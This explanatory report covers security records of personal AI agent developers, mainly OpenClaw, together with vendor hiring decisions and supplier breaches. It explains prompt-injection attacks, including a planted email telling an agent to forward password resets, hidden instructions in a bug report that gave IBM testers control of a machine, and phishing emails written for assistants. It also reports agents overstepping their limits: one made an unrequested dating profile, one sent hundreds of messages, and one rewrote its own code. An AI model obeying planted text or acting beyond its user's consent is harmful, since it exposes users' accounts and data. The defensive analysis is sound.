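# Security track records and safety standards for developers of widely used AI agent software

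## Personal AI agents and what makes up a security record

A personal AI agent is software that uses an AI model to act for one person across email, files, accounts and apps. While a chatbot can help draft a reply to a colleague, an agent can read the colleague's message, work out an answer and send it (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*). To do that, the agent needs the user's messages, passwords and permission to act, so one weakness can expose much of the user's life. Anyone deciding whether to trust such a product, or to hire or buy from its developers, has to ask about the developers' security record, which is the known history of their flaws, fixes, default settings, disclosures and incidents.

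### OpenClaw and the products that followed

The best-known case is OpenClaw, a free, open-source agent that people run on their own computers or rented servers. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian software developer, released it in November 2025 as a weekend project with the working title WhatsApp Relay. It soon became Clawd, or Clawdbot, a pun on Anthropic's model Claude. After Anthropic's lawyers asked for a change, it was called Moltbot for three days in January 2026 before becoming OpenClaw. In the announcement of the final name, Steinberger reported more than 100,000 stars (roughly, bookmarks) on the code-hosting site GitHub and 2 million visitors in one week. *Agents Unleashed*, a newsletter article from the time, traces the surge to a late-January post on the forum Hacker News. Steinberger also wrote that the project had outgrown what one person could maintain, that the new release contained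 34 security-related changes, and that prompt injection, an attack explained below, remained unsolved across the industry. Two weeks later he joined OpenAI and said he planned to move the project into a foundation, according to Help Net Security's *OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger joins OpenAI*.

In February the owner of the ai.com domain, which had cost $70 million, advertised an "easy-to-use and secure implementation of OpenClaw" around the Super Bowl. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found that visitors to the site could only reserve a username, and called it probable vaporware. Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, on September 8 for adults in the United States. Users reach Muse through its own app or WhatsApp, and it can open a browser, fill in forms and negotiate for them. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* announced "always-on agents" on September 29. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils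 "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* described them as able to schedule meetings, arrange travel and debug computer systems.

Meta's Muse runs on a virtual machine, a walled-off computer that exists in software, and each of OpenAI's Dots agents has its own cloud computer, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents*. OpenClaw users choose the machine, model and settings themselves and have to install updates. A company that hosts an agent can fix it for every customer at once, but outsiders see much less of how it works.

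### One request from start to finish

Suppose a user sends the agent a WhatsApp message asking it to summarize unread email and reply to anything about Friday's meeting. In OpenClaw, the message goes to the gateway, a program that runs continuously and connects the chat apps, the AI model and the user's machine. An adapter turns the message into a standard record of sender, text, attachments and channel, according to freeCodeCamp's *How to build and secure a personal AI agent with OpenClaw*. The gateway matches the record to a session, an ongoing conversation with its own history, and queues it. Requests in a session run one at a time because running two at once could corrupt the history or produce conflicting actions.

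The software then assembles what the model will read. According to *Agent loop*, a page of OpenClaw's documentation, this includes a base prompt of standing instructions, a list of skills, some context files and any settings for that run. A skill is an add-on that gives an agent instructions and tools for a kind of task, and the list contains only each skill's name, description and file location. The software also includes the conversation so far. OpenClaw can retrieve what seems relevant from a long-term memory of preferences and past exchanges, according to *Security of OpenClaw Agents*, a survey of the system by Wang, Ba and colleagues (2026).

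All of this goes to the model, often one hosted by Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The model produces only text and cannot open a mailbox itself, but its text can include a request for a tool, containing the tool's name and values such as "unread" and "last seven days". OpenClaw checks that the values have the right form, lets installed plug-ins block the request, and then runs the tool with the user's stored login. Because the mail provider receives valid credentials, it has no particular reason to think that anyone but the user is asking.

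The results go back to the model, which may request another tool, and the cycle repeats until there is an answer to send. The software delivers it to WhatsApp and saves a transcript. By default, OpenClaw lets each attempt run for up to 48 hours. A scheduled job or an incoming email can also start a run without a message from the user, so there may be nobody watching when a tool runs.

### What a planted email can do

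One of the unread emails might come from a stranger and contain a line addressed to the assistant, claiming that the user wants all password-reset emails forwarded to an outside address and then deleted. To produce the summary the user asked for, the agent has to put the stranger's words into the same stretch of text as the user's request, and models cannot reliably distinguish the user's instructions from someone else's. If the model treats the planted line as an instruction, it requests the forwarding tool, and the software carries out the request with the user's login. The stranger can then reset the user's passwords on other accounts.

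The example is adapted from *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), which defines the trifecta as access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Removing any one of these prevents the theft, because there is then nothing worth stealing, no way for the stranger to give orders, or no route for the data to leave. For a personal agent, the third item is better understood as the power to act, since an agent that can delete files or spend money can do harm without sending anything out. But an email assistant needs all three to be useful. In 2026 Willison was still applying the idea to new products, including OpenAI's ChatGPT Work, in posts collected as *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*.

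In this kind of attack, called prompt injection, an attacker plants text in material an agent reads, and the agent wrongly treats it as an instruction. Willison coined the term by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a website runs as a database command. He distinguishes it from jailbreaking, where someone talks a model into breaking its own rules. A jailbreak may embarrass the model's maker, while prompt injection targets the person using the model. He argues that developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss the whole subject as somebody else's problem.

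*The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) demonstrates the mechanism with a harmless algebra quiz. Howard gave the quiz to two AI assistants, Claude and Codex. One version of the file contained a sixth problem that was invisible to a person reading the page but not to software extracting the text. Both assistants noticed something odd about the document but solved the extra problem anyway. Criminals also use this method. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails written to manipulate AI assistants as well as human readers.

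OpenClaw puts markers around outside text to label it untrusted, and removes strings that some models would read as the start of a new speaker's turn. Restricting who may message the agent gives limited protection, because attacks can be hidden in the material it reads. Using a better model reduces the risk. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* cites a 2026 contest with 272,000 attacks in which the success rate was 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, counting only attacks where the agent did the harmful thing and also hid it from the user. The same guidance warns that human attackers who adapt to a defense have succeeded more than 80% of the time. Even at a 0.5% success rate, someone who sends 200 emails has about a 63% chance that at least one will work, if the attempts are independent.

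### Three ways an agent can fail

An ordinary software flaw is a mistake in the program that an attacker can exploit without manipulating the model. Wang and colleagues cite a report by the firm Oasis Security that a malicious webpage could hijack an OpenClaw agent on a visitor's computer during normal browsing, without a browser plug-in or any deliberate action by the user. Programmers have long experience fixing such flaws by correcting the faulty code and releasing a new version.

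Prompt injection can succeed even when all the code works as intended. For example, an agent's mail tool may correctly fetch an email and its forwarding tool correctly forward it, but only because the model mistook a sentence in the email for an instruction. Developers can make such attacks less likely to succeed and limit the damage, but no update yet makes a model immune.

An agent can also go wrong with no attacker involved. Jack Luo, a computer science student, set up an OpenClaw agent to explore what it could do. He later discovered that it had created a profile for him on an experimental dating site and was screening matches, which he had not explicitly told it to do. News reports in February 2026 framed the incident as a matter of consent. A search for vulnerabilities would have missed the problem, because the agent used permissions Luo had given it, but in a way he did not expect.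 Narrower permissions, a request for confirmation or an undo button might have helped.

Real cases can combine these failures. Security Boulevard's *Compromise OpenClaw with prompt injections in message objects* (2026) covers research in which an instruction in a chat message, invisible to the victim, crossed a trust boundary and led the agent to run the attacker's code. (A trust boundary separates parts of a system that have different rights, so requests that cross it must be checked.) The researchers reported this privately, and OpenClaw's team shipped a fix in version 2026.4.23. The fix dealt with the reported problem but not the general one, and there is still no standard for how software should turn messages into text before a model reads them.

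*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar mixture in a commercial product, an assistant that fixed bugs in code on GitHub. The IBM researchers hid instructions in a bug report by attaching them to an empty link, which a human reviewer saw as blank space. The assistant read the hidden text and ran commands from its approved list. Two of those commands had little-known features for launching other programs, which gave the testers control of the machine. The machine was poorly isolated, and from it they could reach copies of other customers' code. The break-in began with prompt injection and became serious because of ordinary security flaws. Before the test, the product's developers had relied partly on the idea that users who assigned a bug to the assistant had consented to anything it then did.

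### The parts of a security record

The most visible part of a security record is the list of flaws that people have found. A security advisory is a report of a flaw, which the maintainers may keep private while they work on a repair and then publish, usually with the affected versions and the remedy. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a public catalogue that gives each listed flaw its own number, so that people can be sure they are discussing the same one. Some published advisories have no CVE number, which is one reason counts of flaws in the same product differ.

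The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10, with scores from 7.0 rated high and scores from 9.0 rated critical. The base score depends on how an attacker reaches the flaw, how difficult the attack is, what access or help it requires, and how badly it could damage the secrecy, accuracy or availability of data. It does not account for how likely an attack is or how many people run the software in a dangerous configuration. The system also suits a defect in a particular version far better than a model's general tendency to obey planted text, and a mistake that an agent makes unprompted may never enter the catalogue.

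A long list of published flaws can result from careless work or from many people looking for flaws. OpenClaw's code is public, and the project had passed 330,000 GitHub stars by the time of Wang and colleagues' survey. Eykholt and colleagues point out that commercial agents get less scrutiny because their code is closed, but the two they tested had weaknesses much like those already known from open-source agents. A company may therefore have few published flaws because few people have examined its software.

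The speed and quality of fixes are therefore more informative than the count. Speed includes the time from a private report to a release and, for software like OpenClaw, the time until users install that release. Quality is harder to judge from outside. In the IBM case, the developers had banned one dangerous option of a file-search command but left a nearly equivalent one available. Willison observes that vendors have usually responded to prompt injection by closing the route through which data escaped. That protects users of a finished product, but it cannot protect people who combine tools from different sources themselves.

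Default settings matter because many people never change them, and OpenClaw's are cautious in some respects but not in others. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, a normal installation accepts connections only from the same machine, and most chat channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code instead of processing the message. But container images, the packaged copies that many people use on servers, listen on an exposed address by default. An agent with the messaging tool can send messages across different conversations and chat services, and the sandbox, which limits what a program can reach, stays off until the user turns it on.

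A developer's openness to security reports depends on whether it has a private reporting channel, whether someone answers it, and what the developer counts as a flaw. OpenClaw publishes a list of behaviors that it considers "not vulnerabilities by design" and another of common findings that it closes without action. Its security model sets one trust boundary around each gateway, so a researcher who expects strong isolation between people sharing a gateway may report behavior that the maintainers consider correct. Publishing these rules is better than leaving researchers to guess, but the number of accepted flaws partly depends on what the maintainers chose to count as one.

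A developer's conduct after an incident covers how soon it tells the people affected, how fully it explains the cause, and whether it changes anything. Much of this depends on who holds the evidence. OpenClaw has a guide for operators on containing a suspected break-in, replacing passwords and keys, and collecting records. Because the agent runs on the user's machine, much of that work falls to the user. When a company runs the agent, the company has most of the logs, and customers may learn only what it decides to tell them.

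## How AI companies have judged security records when hiring and partnering

### OpenAI hires OpenClaw's creator

Steinberger announced on February 14, 2026 that he was joining OpenAI, and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed it the next day. OpenClaw was less than three months old. By Willison's count, it had 196,000 GitHub stars and 10,000 recorded changes to its code from 600 contributors.

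OpenClaw's security problems were already in the news. Mijares Torres (2026), in *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*, mentioned a user whose agent "went rogue" and sent hundreds of messages after getting access to iMessage, and also cited experts who warned that OpenClaw had all three parts of the lethal trifecta. Steinberger had acknowledged some of the problems in January. OpenAI almost certainly knew all of this when it hired him.

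In his post, Altman wrote that Steinberger would "drive the next generation of personal agents" and that OpenClaw would "live in a foundation" as an open-source project with OpenAI's continued support, but he did not mention security.

Steinberger briefly mentioned safety on his website, steipete.me. He wrote that he had spent the previous week in San Francisco talking with the major AI labs, and that his next mission was "to build an agent that even my mum can use". He said this would need a much broader change, access to the latest models and research, and "a lot more thought on how to do it safely". This amounts to an admission that OpenClaw was not yet suitable for someone like his mother. He had spent 13 years building a company and did not want to build another, and he thought OpenAI was the fastest way to reach everyone. OpenAI was already sponsoring OpenClaw and had promised to let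 him spend time on it.

OpenAI hired Steinberger without buying OpenClaw, so the code and the work of fixing it stayed with the project. OpenAI and the project remained close, however. By the spring, Steinberger was running a team inside OpenAI called Claw Labs, which he described on the OpenClaw blog as working on "shared product improvements". OpenAI was also giving the project free use of its models and Codex Security, a tool that looks for flaws in code and proposes repairs. Steinberger used to publish each new version of OpenClaw alone, but by then a foundation employee also had to take part, and each release went through scripted checks and a sign-off.

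The foundation launched that summer as an American nonprofit, with full-time staff for the first time and OpenAI among its major donors. According to OpenClaw's announcement, "Peter keeps making the calls, especially the technical ones." The project describes itself as independent, and its license lets anyone copy and change the code, but Peter Steinberger, its chief technical decision-maker, works for OpenAI, which sells a competing product. *OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger claims he spent $10 million in tokens* (Cawley, 2026) suggests he was still there in late October.

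### The argument over the hire

Critics said that OpenAI had rewarded a developer for neglecting basic controls. flyingpenguin's *OpenClaw Creator Makes Strong Case Against OpenClaw*, a blog post published within days of the hire, bases this criticism on a three-hour interview that Steinberger had given. At first, only a sentence in the prompt of OpenClaw's public bot on the chat service Discord, telling it to listen to its creator, stopped strangers from commanding it. This is weak protection because a cleverly worded message may cause the model to disregard the instruction. Ordinary code that checks the sender's account against an approved list is safer because the wording of a message cannot change the result.

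The post also criticizes OpenClaw for loading skills as text files without digital signatures, which would have let it check who published a file and whether anyone had changed it since. The agent could also rewrite its own source code, which Steinberger said he had not planned. The post argues that any security review would have caught these problems in its first week, yet OpenAI and Meta had competed to hire him. It concludes that neither company seems to have asked about basic controls. That conclusion is a guess, because the post has no evidence of what OpenAI examined before it made an offer. The company could have found all of these problems and hired him anyway.

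Steinberger and flyingpenguin also disagree about how much protection a better model gives. Steinberger warned users against cheap or locally run models because they are "very gullible". flyingpenguin replies that people who think their model is too smart to be tricked will give it more access and check its work less, which could cancel out the benefit. This is plausible, but the post goes too far in saying that confidence in better models has no empirical basis. In the contest that OpenClaw's own guidance cites, attack success rates differed seventeenfold between two leading models. A better model does help, but not enough to justify removing the other controls, because an attacker can keep trying.

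The defense of the hire comes mainly from Steinberger and his project. They argue that making a safe agent for ordinary people takes research, strong models and security staff, which OpenAI has and a lone developer lacks. Steinberger concedes that no software that runs tools, holds credentials and installs plug-ins "is safe by default", but argues that OpenClaw improved quickly because it was open and so many people were examining it. On this view, OpenAI hired him for what he might build with proper support, and a hobby project from his first three months is weak evidence of that. But he released the project to the public and hundreds of thousands of people took an interest in it, and how a developer handles sudden popularity is also part of a security record.

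If the critics are right, OpenClaw's security should have stagnated after its creator changed jobs, and OpenAI should put convenience ahead of controls in its agent. Other developers should also have learned that a popular product with poor security can still lead to a very good job. If the defenders are right, OpenClaw should have gained staff and better processes, and OpenAI's agent should have safer default settings than OpenClaw had in February.

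The critics predicted OpenClaw's staffing poorly. flyingpenguin wrote that Steinberger had left and that a single security hire was still the entire team, but Steinberger kept making the technical decisions, and by the summer the foundation employed six engineers. The Chinese technology company Tencent had also assigned full-time maintainers to work on security, stability and ClawHub, the public marketplace for OpenClaw skills. Steinberger says the project tightened its rules on what agents may do, even where this removed features for regular users. OpenClaw itself is the source for these developments, although outsiders can check changes to public code. The critics have a better case on default settings, since OpenClaw's sandbox is still off.

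Dots, the agent that OpenAI announced in September, is a better test because OpenAI chose its defaults itself. The claim about incentives is much harder to test, since nobody can observe what other developers would have done if OpenAI had hired someone else. Both this claim and the defenders' claim could be true, because the hire could have made OpenClaw safer and also led other developers to think that security can wait.

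### Meta buys Moltbook

A deal involving Moltbook that Meta made less than a month later gives some support to the critics' worry about incentives. Moltbook is a social network on which AI agents, many of them running OpenClaw, post messages and reply to each other. Matt Schlicht, one of its founders, said publicly that AI had written all of its code.

Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* describes how the security company's researchers found a key to Moltbook's database within minutes of browsing the site on January 31. The key was in the code that every visitor's browser downloads. Such a key can safely be public if the database limits which records each visitor may read or change. Moltbook's database had no such limits, so anyone with the key could read 1.5 million agents' login tokens, about 35,000 email addresses and thousands of private messages, some of which contained passwords for other services.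 A stranger could use a token to post as the agent it belonged to.

Visitors could also edit existing posts. This was arguably worse than the leak, because agents read the posts, so an attacker could have exposed thousands of agents to prompt injections at once.

Moltbook's handling of the report was better than its original design. Wiz sent the details at 22:06 UTC, and Moltbook had fixed the flaw by 01:00, after four rounds of repairs. The first round stopped outsiders from reading the most sensitive records but still let them change posts, and Wiz had to point out what remained. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, found the same flaw independently, so criminals could have found it too, though Wiz does not say whether any did.

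Fortune (2026) covered the exposure on February 2, and on March 10 Meta announced it was buying Moltbook and hiring Schlicht and his co-founder, Ben Parr. Ars Technica's *Meta acquires Moltbook, the AI agent social network* (2026) quotes Meta's praise for the founders' "approach to connecting agents through an always-on directory" and its hope of offering "innovative, secure agentic experiences to everyone". The praise is a little odd given Wiz's findings. A directory of agents is useful only if each entry belongs to the agent it names, and for a time anyone could have impersonated any agent on Moltbook. The site also had no way to check whether an "agent" was a person with a script, and its 1.5 million agents had only about 17,000 human owners.

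The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* lists the site's failings and observes that none of them was "disqualifying". Meta did buy the site despite them, but it could have reached that decision in several ways. It may have examined the flaws and judged them easy to repair. It may have wanted the founders and their idea and planned to discard the code. Or it may not have looked closely. Meta's public statement is consistent with all three explanations, though they would imply different levels of concern about a security record.

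Companies have also hired people for their security expertise. In the same week as the Moltbook deal, OpenAI announced that it was buying Promptfoo, which tests agents for risky behavior, according to Fortune's *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook* (2026). In June Meta hired Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo, three founders of the security startup Virtue AI, along with other members of its team. An internal memo seen by Axios called safe and reliable systems "foundational" as Meta built more capable agents. Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026) reports that Li and Song would answer to an executive at Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division the Moltbook founders had joined.

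A company can reasonably hire inventive builders and security specialists separately, which is roughly what defenders of the Steinberger hire have in mind. This works only if the specialists can delay or change what the builders want to release. Neither company has said who would have the final say if the two groups disagreed.

Some of OpenClaw's partners have instead used the software and put their own controls around it. Nvidia's NemoClaw installs OpenClaw with OpenShell, which Nvidia supplies as a secure environment for running it. Microsoft built an office agent called Scout on OpenClaw technology, gave it an identity separate from the user's and added its own security controls. Tencent set up a direct channel between its security team and the project for sharing information about flaws. OpenClaw presents these partnerships as signs of confidence in the software. They also suggest that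 the partners did not think a standard installation was safe enough for their customers.

### Suppliers that lost data

OpenAI was less forgiving toward a supplier whose security breach exposed data about OpenAI's users. Mixpanel provided software that recorded how people used OpenAI's website for developers. On November 9, 2025, Mixpanel learned that an attacker had broken into its systems and copied customer data, and on November 25 it gave OpenAI the affected records. OpenAI disclosed the breach the next day in *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025). The records included names, email addresses, approximate locations and browser details, but no chats, passwords or payment information. OpenAI had removed Mixpanel from its services and announced that it had stopped using the company. In December, OpenAI added that the breach had also affected some ChatGPT users and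 that it had notified them along with everyone else.

In the notice, OpenAI was unusually clear about its decision but explained very little of its reasoning. Mixpanel may have broken a term of its contract, taken too long to hand over the records, or been easy to replace. OpenAI wrote that it holds suppliers to "the highest bar for security and privacy", and that it was expanding its reviews and raising its requirements for all of them. It did not list the requirements, so another supplier could not tell from the notice what would lead OpenAI to end its contract.

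A breach at Mercor in March 2026 put several AI companies in a similar position at once. Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other experts to produce training data, and its customers have included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The attack reached Mercor through other people's software. A hacking group called TeamPCP tampered with Trivy, a tool developers use to find security problems, and through it obtained the login of a maintainer of LiteLLM, a free library that connects programs to AI services. The group then published two versions of LiteLLM that stole passwords and keys from any computer that installed them. TechInformed's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to compromised LiteLLM packages* gives March 24 as LiteLLM's date for their release. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) dates the attack to March 27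 and reports that the bad versions were available for about 40 minutes.

Mercor confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. The extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company did not answer specific questions about those claims. A class action filed on April 1 alleged that poor security had exposed more than 40,000 people to identity theft. The AI companies also risked competitors learning how they chose and labeled their training data.

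Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely and made no public statement, while OpenAI investigated and let its current projects continue. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* and The Next Web give the same account, but both rely on Wired's reporting, so neither independently confirms the other.

It is unclear whether Meta has resumed working with Mercor. In June, Mercor (2026) announced that it had completed its investigation and found that "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts had sensitive information affected, and that very little customer information was affected. It also said that every frontier lab had given it more work since the spring. Two weeks later, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reported that Mercor had lost Meta's business because of the breach, and named only OpenAI, Anthropic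 and Google as customers. Mercor may not count Meta as a frontier lab, Meta may have returned without saying so, or one of the accounts may be wrong.

The breach did not ruin Mercor. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* puts the company's gross revenue for the first half of 2026 at $614 million, overwhelmingly from companies that build AI models. Half of that period came before the attack, so the figure cannot show how customers reacted. Mercor's dependence on these few buyers gives them considerable power to demand better security without leaving.

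OpenAI therefore dropped a supplier that had lost names and email addresses, but kept working with one that might have lost OpenAI's training secrets. The simplest explanation is that a network of millions of experts is much harder to replace than a website analytics service. How the breaches happened may also have mattered, since Mercor was one of many victims of an attack on shared software. OpenAI has not explained why it treated the two suppliers differently. If ease of replacement is the main reason, then whether a supplier keeps its contract is a poor guide to how good its security was.

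### What a security certificate can show

Few customers can investigate a supplier's security themselves, so many ask for an outside assessment. The most common in the United States is a SOC 2 report, in which an independent auditor gives an opinion on a company's controls, such as how it grants access to its systems and approves changes to its code. A Type I report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date, and a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and an outside body can certify that a company meets it.

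LiteLLM advertised both SOC 2 Type II and ISO 27001 on its page for business customers, according to TechInformed. It had hired a startup called Delve to help obtain its certifications. Days before the attack on LiteLLM, an anonymous writer using the name deepdelver accused the startup, in a piece titled *Delve*, of inventing evidence, writing auditors' conclusions for them and using firms that approved reports without real checks. Delve denied this on March 20, saying that it did not conduct audits, that independent licensed auditors issued every final report, and that customers could bring their own auditor. Four days later it offered customers free repeat audits and free penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into a system.

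Digital Today reported that LiteLLM then ended its relationship with Delve and said it would seek certification again through another company. This shows that LiteLLM no longer wanted to rely on the certificates, but not that they were false. The accusations against Delve remain disputed.

The attackers got in with a maintainer's login, which they had stolen by tampering with a security tool, so it would also be wrong to blame the breach on a bad certificate. A careful auditor might have asked how LiteLLM protected the logins used to publish new versions, and that might have helped. But a company can have good controls, pass an honest audit and still install a malicious update from someone it trusts.

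Sulat's *The $300 million compliance factory that certified nothing* argues that most buyers see a SOC 2 badge and never request the full report, which can run to 80 pages, and that many who do request it lack the expertise to judge it. The badge omits the report's most useful details: the auditor's name, the systems and dates the audit covered, and the tests in which a control failed.

SOC 2 covers how a company runs its service, and a company can protect its servers and vet its employees while selling a personal agent that follows instructions hidden in an email. A certificate also does not show how many flaws outsiders have found or how quickly the company fixed them. When OpenClaw runs on a user's own laptop, an audit of the project's offices would miss most of the risk. A certificate is reasonable evidence that a supplier has basic procedures, but it cannot replace a security record.

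### Written criteria

OpenAI and Meta do not appear to have published any criteria for judging the security record of a person they hire or a company they buy. They may still assess these records privately. Employers have good reasons to keep their opinions of candidates private, and a buyer that finds serious flaws during a negotiation should not publish them until they are fixed. Outsiders can therefore see whom a company hired, but cannot tell whether it investigated the person's record and accepted the risk or never investigated.

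Ordinary staff vetting would not fill this gap. A background check is meant to find out whether a person is honest about their past and might steal or leak secrets. Steinberger could pass any such check without the company learning whether OpenClaw had safe default settings. Judging that would take a technical review of the software and of how its developer had responded to reports of flaws. A company could publish the questions used in such a review without publishing the answers about any particular person.

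Supplier requirements should be easier to publish, because many suppliers have to meet the same ones. They could include the changes Mercor listed after its breach. Mercor audited all the outside software it depends on, began replacing passwords and keys regularly, tightened its network controls, and arranged round-the-clock monitoring. It also hired independent researchers to attack its systems with inside knowledge of how they work. A customer could write each of these measures into a contract and ask for proof. As long as OpenAI keeps its supplier requirements private, outsiders can't check whether it has raised them as promised.

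Companies that let outsiders publish apps or skills for their agents also have to judge thousands of developers they have never met. ClawHub uses an automated scanner to flag suspicious skills, and authors can appeal. In a single month in the spring of 2026, its team closed more than 700 moderation cases. About 460 of them, nearly two-thirds, were appeals from authors whose skills the scanner had wrongly flagged. The figures do not show how many harmful skills it missed. A scan also covers only the version it checks, and later versions can be harmful. Developers had good reason to trust the LiteLLM library until an attacker stole a maintainer's login and published a new version.

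## What vulnerability reports say about OpenClaw

AI companies publish little about how they judge other developers, so outsiders have to assess security records themselves. They have plenty of material on OpenClaw because its code is open and its maintainers publish the vulnerability reports they accept. A university group and several security companies have studied these flaws, and their results support points on both sides of the argument over Steinberger's hire.

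### The project's own figures

By OpenClaw's count, its maintainers received 1,309 advisories through GitHub between January 10 and April 30, 2026, an average of about 12 a day.

| Severity label | Received | Published | Closed as invalid | Share published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 109 | 14 | 95 | 13% |
| All others | 1,200 | 521 | 651 | 43% |
| Total | 1,309 | 535 | 746 | 41% |

The remaining 28 advisories were presumably still open.

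OpenClaw had 535 published security advisories in almost four months, nearly five a day, and 14 of them were critical. Hostile researchers can't have invented these flaws, because OpenClaw's own maintainers accepted them. The maintainers also rejected 57% of the 1,309 reports and 87% of those labelled critical. Counting every report as a vulnerability would therefore greatly exaggerate the problem, but the rejected reports don't make the accepted flaws any less serious.

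Steinberger blames the bad reports on incentives. He calls each CVE against OpenClaw "a career trophy", and complains that the security industry rewards people for disclosing flaws rather than repairing them. OpenClaw has told researchers that it has no budget for paid reports, so money from the project is not the incentive. Other projects also receive bad reports. In January the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying for reports after receiving too many that sounded technical but described nothing an attacker could use.

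The low share for critical reports may also be partly due to how GitHub displays them. A maintainer who accepts a report labelled critical can lower its rating before publishing it. The report would then count as a published flaw in the second row of the table, making the share in the critical row lower than it should be. The totals don't show how often this happened.

### What OpenClaw counts as a flaw

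The maintainers judge reports against SECURITY.md, a file in the project's code that describes what OpenClaw is supposed to protect. Its central assumption is that each agent serves one trusted person. Anyone who can log in to a gateway counts as that person, or as someone that person trusts completely, and may do whatever the agent can do.

If two colleagues share a gateway and one reads the other's conversations with the agent, OpenClaw's policy treats this as expected behavior, though it would be a serious flaw in most office software. Under the policy, colleagues who want privacy from each other should run separate gateways. OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, a page of guidance for users, extends the assumption of trust to "a mutually trusting team" but no further.

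Several other kinds of report fail for the same reason. OpenClaw gives an installed plug-in the same trust as any other program on the user's computer, so its reading private files does not count as a flaw in OpenClaw, although its loading without permission would. By default, the agent can run commands on the user's machine without asking, and the guidance describes this as intentional.

OpenClaw treats prompt injection similarly. A researcher has to show that planted text got the agent past a login check, a policy or the sandbox; showing that it manipulated the model is not enough. An apparently older version of the file excluded prompt injection altogether. However, OpenClaw accepts reports that a manipulated model could change the agent's security settings. OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, explains that the project does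 not treat the model as a trusted party.

There is a good case for rules like these. People install OpenClaw to run commands for them, so the maintainers learn nothing new from a report that it does. Steinberger says the project needed a way to tell a real breach of a boundary from "OpenClaw doing expected OpenClaw things".

The rules also leave some dangers out of the count. If a user loses control of an email account because the agent obeyed a planted message, the rules don't treat that as a vulnerability. The assumption of one trusted person also fits less well as the software spreads. Steinberger says companies now run OpenClaw in production, and the project's blog advertises a Multiplayer feature for people who work together. The 746 closed reports therefore probably include both mistaken reports and accurate reports of risks OpenClaw had decided to accept, and the total does not separate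 them.

### Where the flaws are

The most thorough independent study is *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026), by Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu of Texas A&M University. They classified 470 advisories dated January 31 to April 15 by the part of the software at fault and the stage of an attack at which the flaw would be useful. They also compared the code before and after selected repairs. Outsiders generally cannot see private reports that maintainers have closed, so their total of 470 is best compared with the 535 published advisories, not the 1,309 received.

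| Part of OpenClaw | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Connections to the gateway | 121 | 25.7% |
| Connections to chat apps | 119 | 25.3% |
| Rules on which commands may run | 77 | 16.4% |
| Handling of tool requests | 69 | 14.7% |
| Sandbox | 39 | 8.3% |
| Distribution of plug-ins and skills | 28 | 6.0% |
| Text the model reads | 11 | 2.3% |
| Three other parts | 6 | 1.3% |

The gateway had the most flaws and the most serious ones, with 7 rated critical and 47 rated high. An attacker who controls it can reach everything connected to it.

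Only 11 advisories concerned the text the model reads, which is where prompt injection happens. This count does not show how large a problem prompt injection is, because OpenClaw closes reports that show only that the model was manipulated. Most successful injections would therefore never appear in the data.

Many of the flaws share a few causes. Suwansathit and colleagues examined 35 flaws in the chat connections and found 13 cases in which OpenClaw checked senders by a name they could change. On Telegram, for example, each account has a permanent number, but its owner can give up its username. If the user's approved list contained a username, whoever held that name could command the agent. The developers of each connection had made the same mistake separately, because OpenClaw had no shared code for checking identity.

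OpenClaw's developers had treated the Telegram mistake as a feature, and one of their automated tests confirmed that people on the approved list could get in by username. When the maintainers fixed the flaw, they kept the test but reversed its expected result. They also wrote a tool that replaced usernames in existing settings with account numbers, so the update would not lock out legitimate contacts.

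In another 10 of the 35 flaws, OpenClaw accepted incoming messages without properly checking that they came from the chat service. The last 12 leaked credentials or let outside content reach the agent. Most of the repairs that the researchers describe in detail removed a risky shortcut and needed no new security technology. This suggests that the developers could have built the safer version from the start, but chose convenience or didn't think through the danger.

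OpenClaw checked whether a command was safe by applying rules to its text, but the same command can be written in many ways, and researchers kept finding versions that the rules did not recognize. Each discovery led to another advisory, even though they all came from the same faulty assumption that a command's text is enough to show whether it is safe.

The security company CertiK reviewed data up to March 18 for its *OpenClaw Security Report* (2026) and reached much the same conclusions. It counted more than 60 ways around OpenClaw's lists of approved senders, and found that the software often checked one thing and then did another. It also judged careless installation to be at least as dangerous as faulty code. No advisory would record that risk, because in such cases the software works as its developers intended.

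Severity ratings can also understate risk because CVSS scores flaws one at a time. Suwansathit and colleagues identified three flaws, each rated moderate or high, that an attacker could combine to take over the machine without logging in. A user who fixes only critical flaws might leave all three in place.

### What individual companies found

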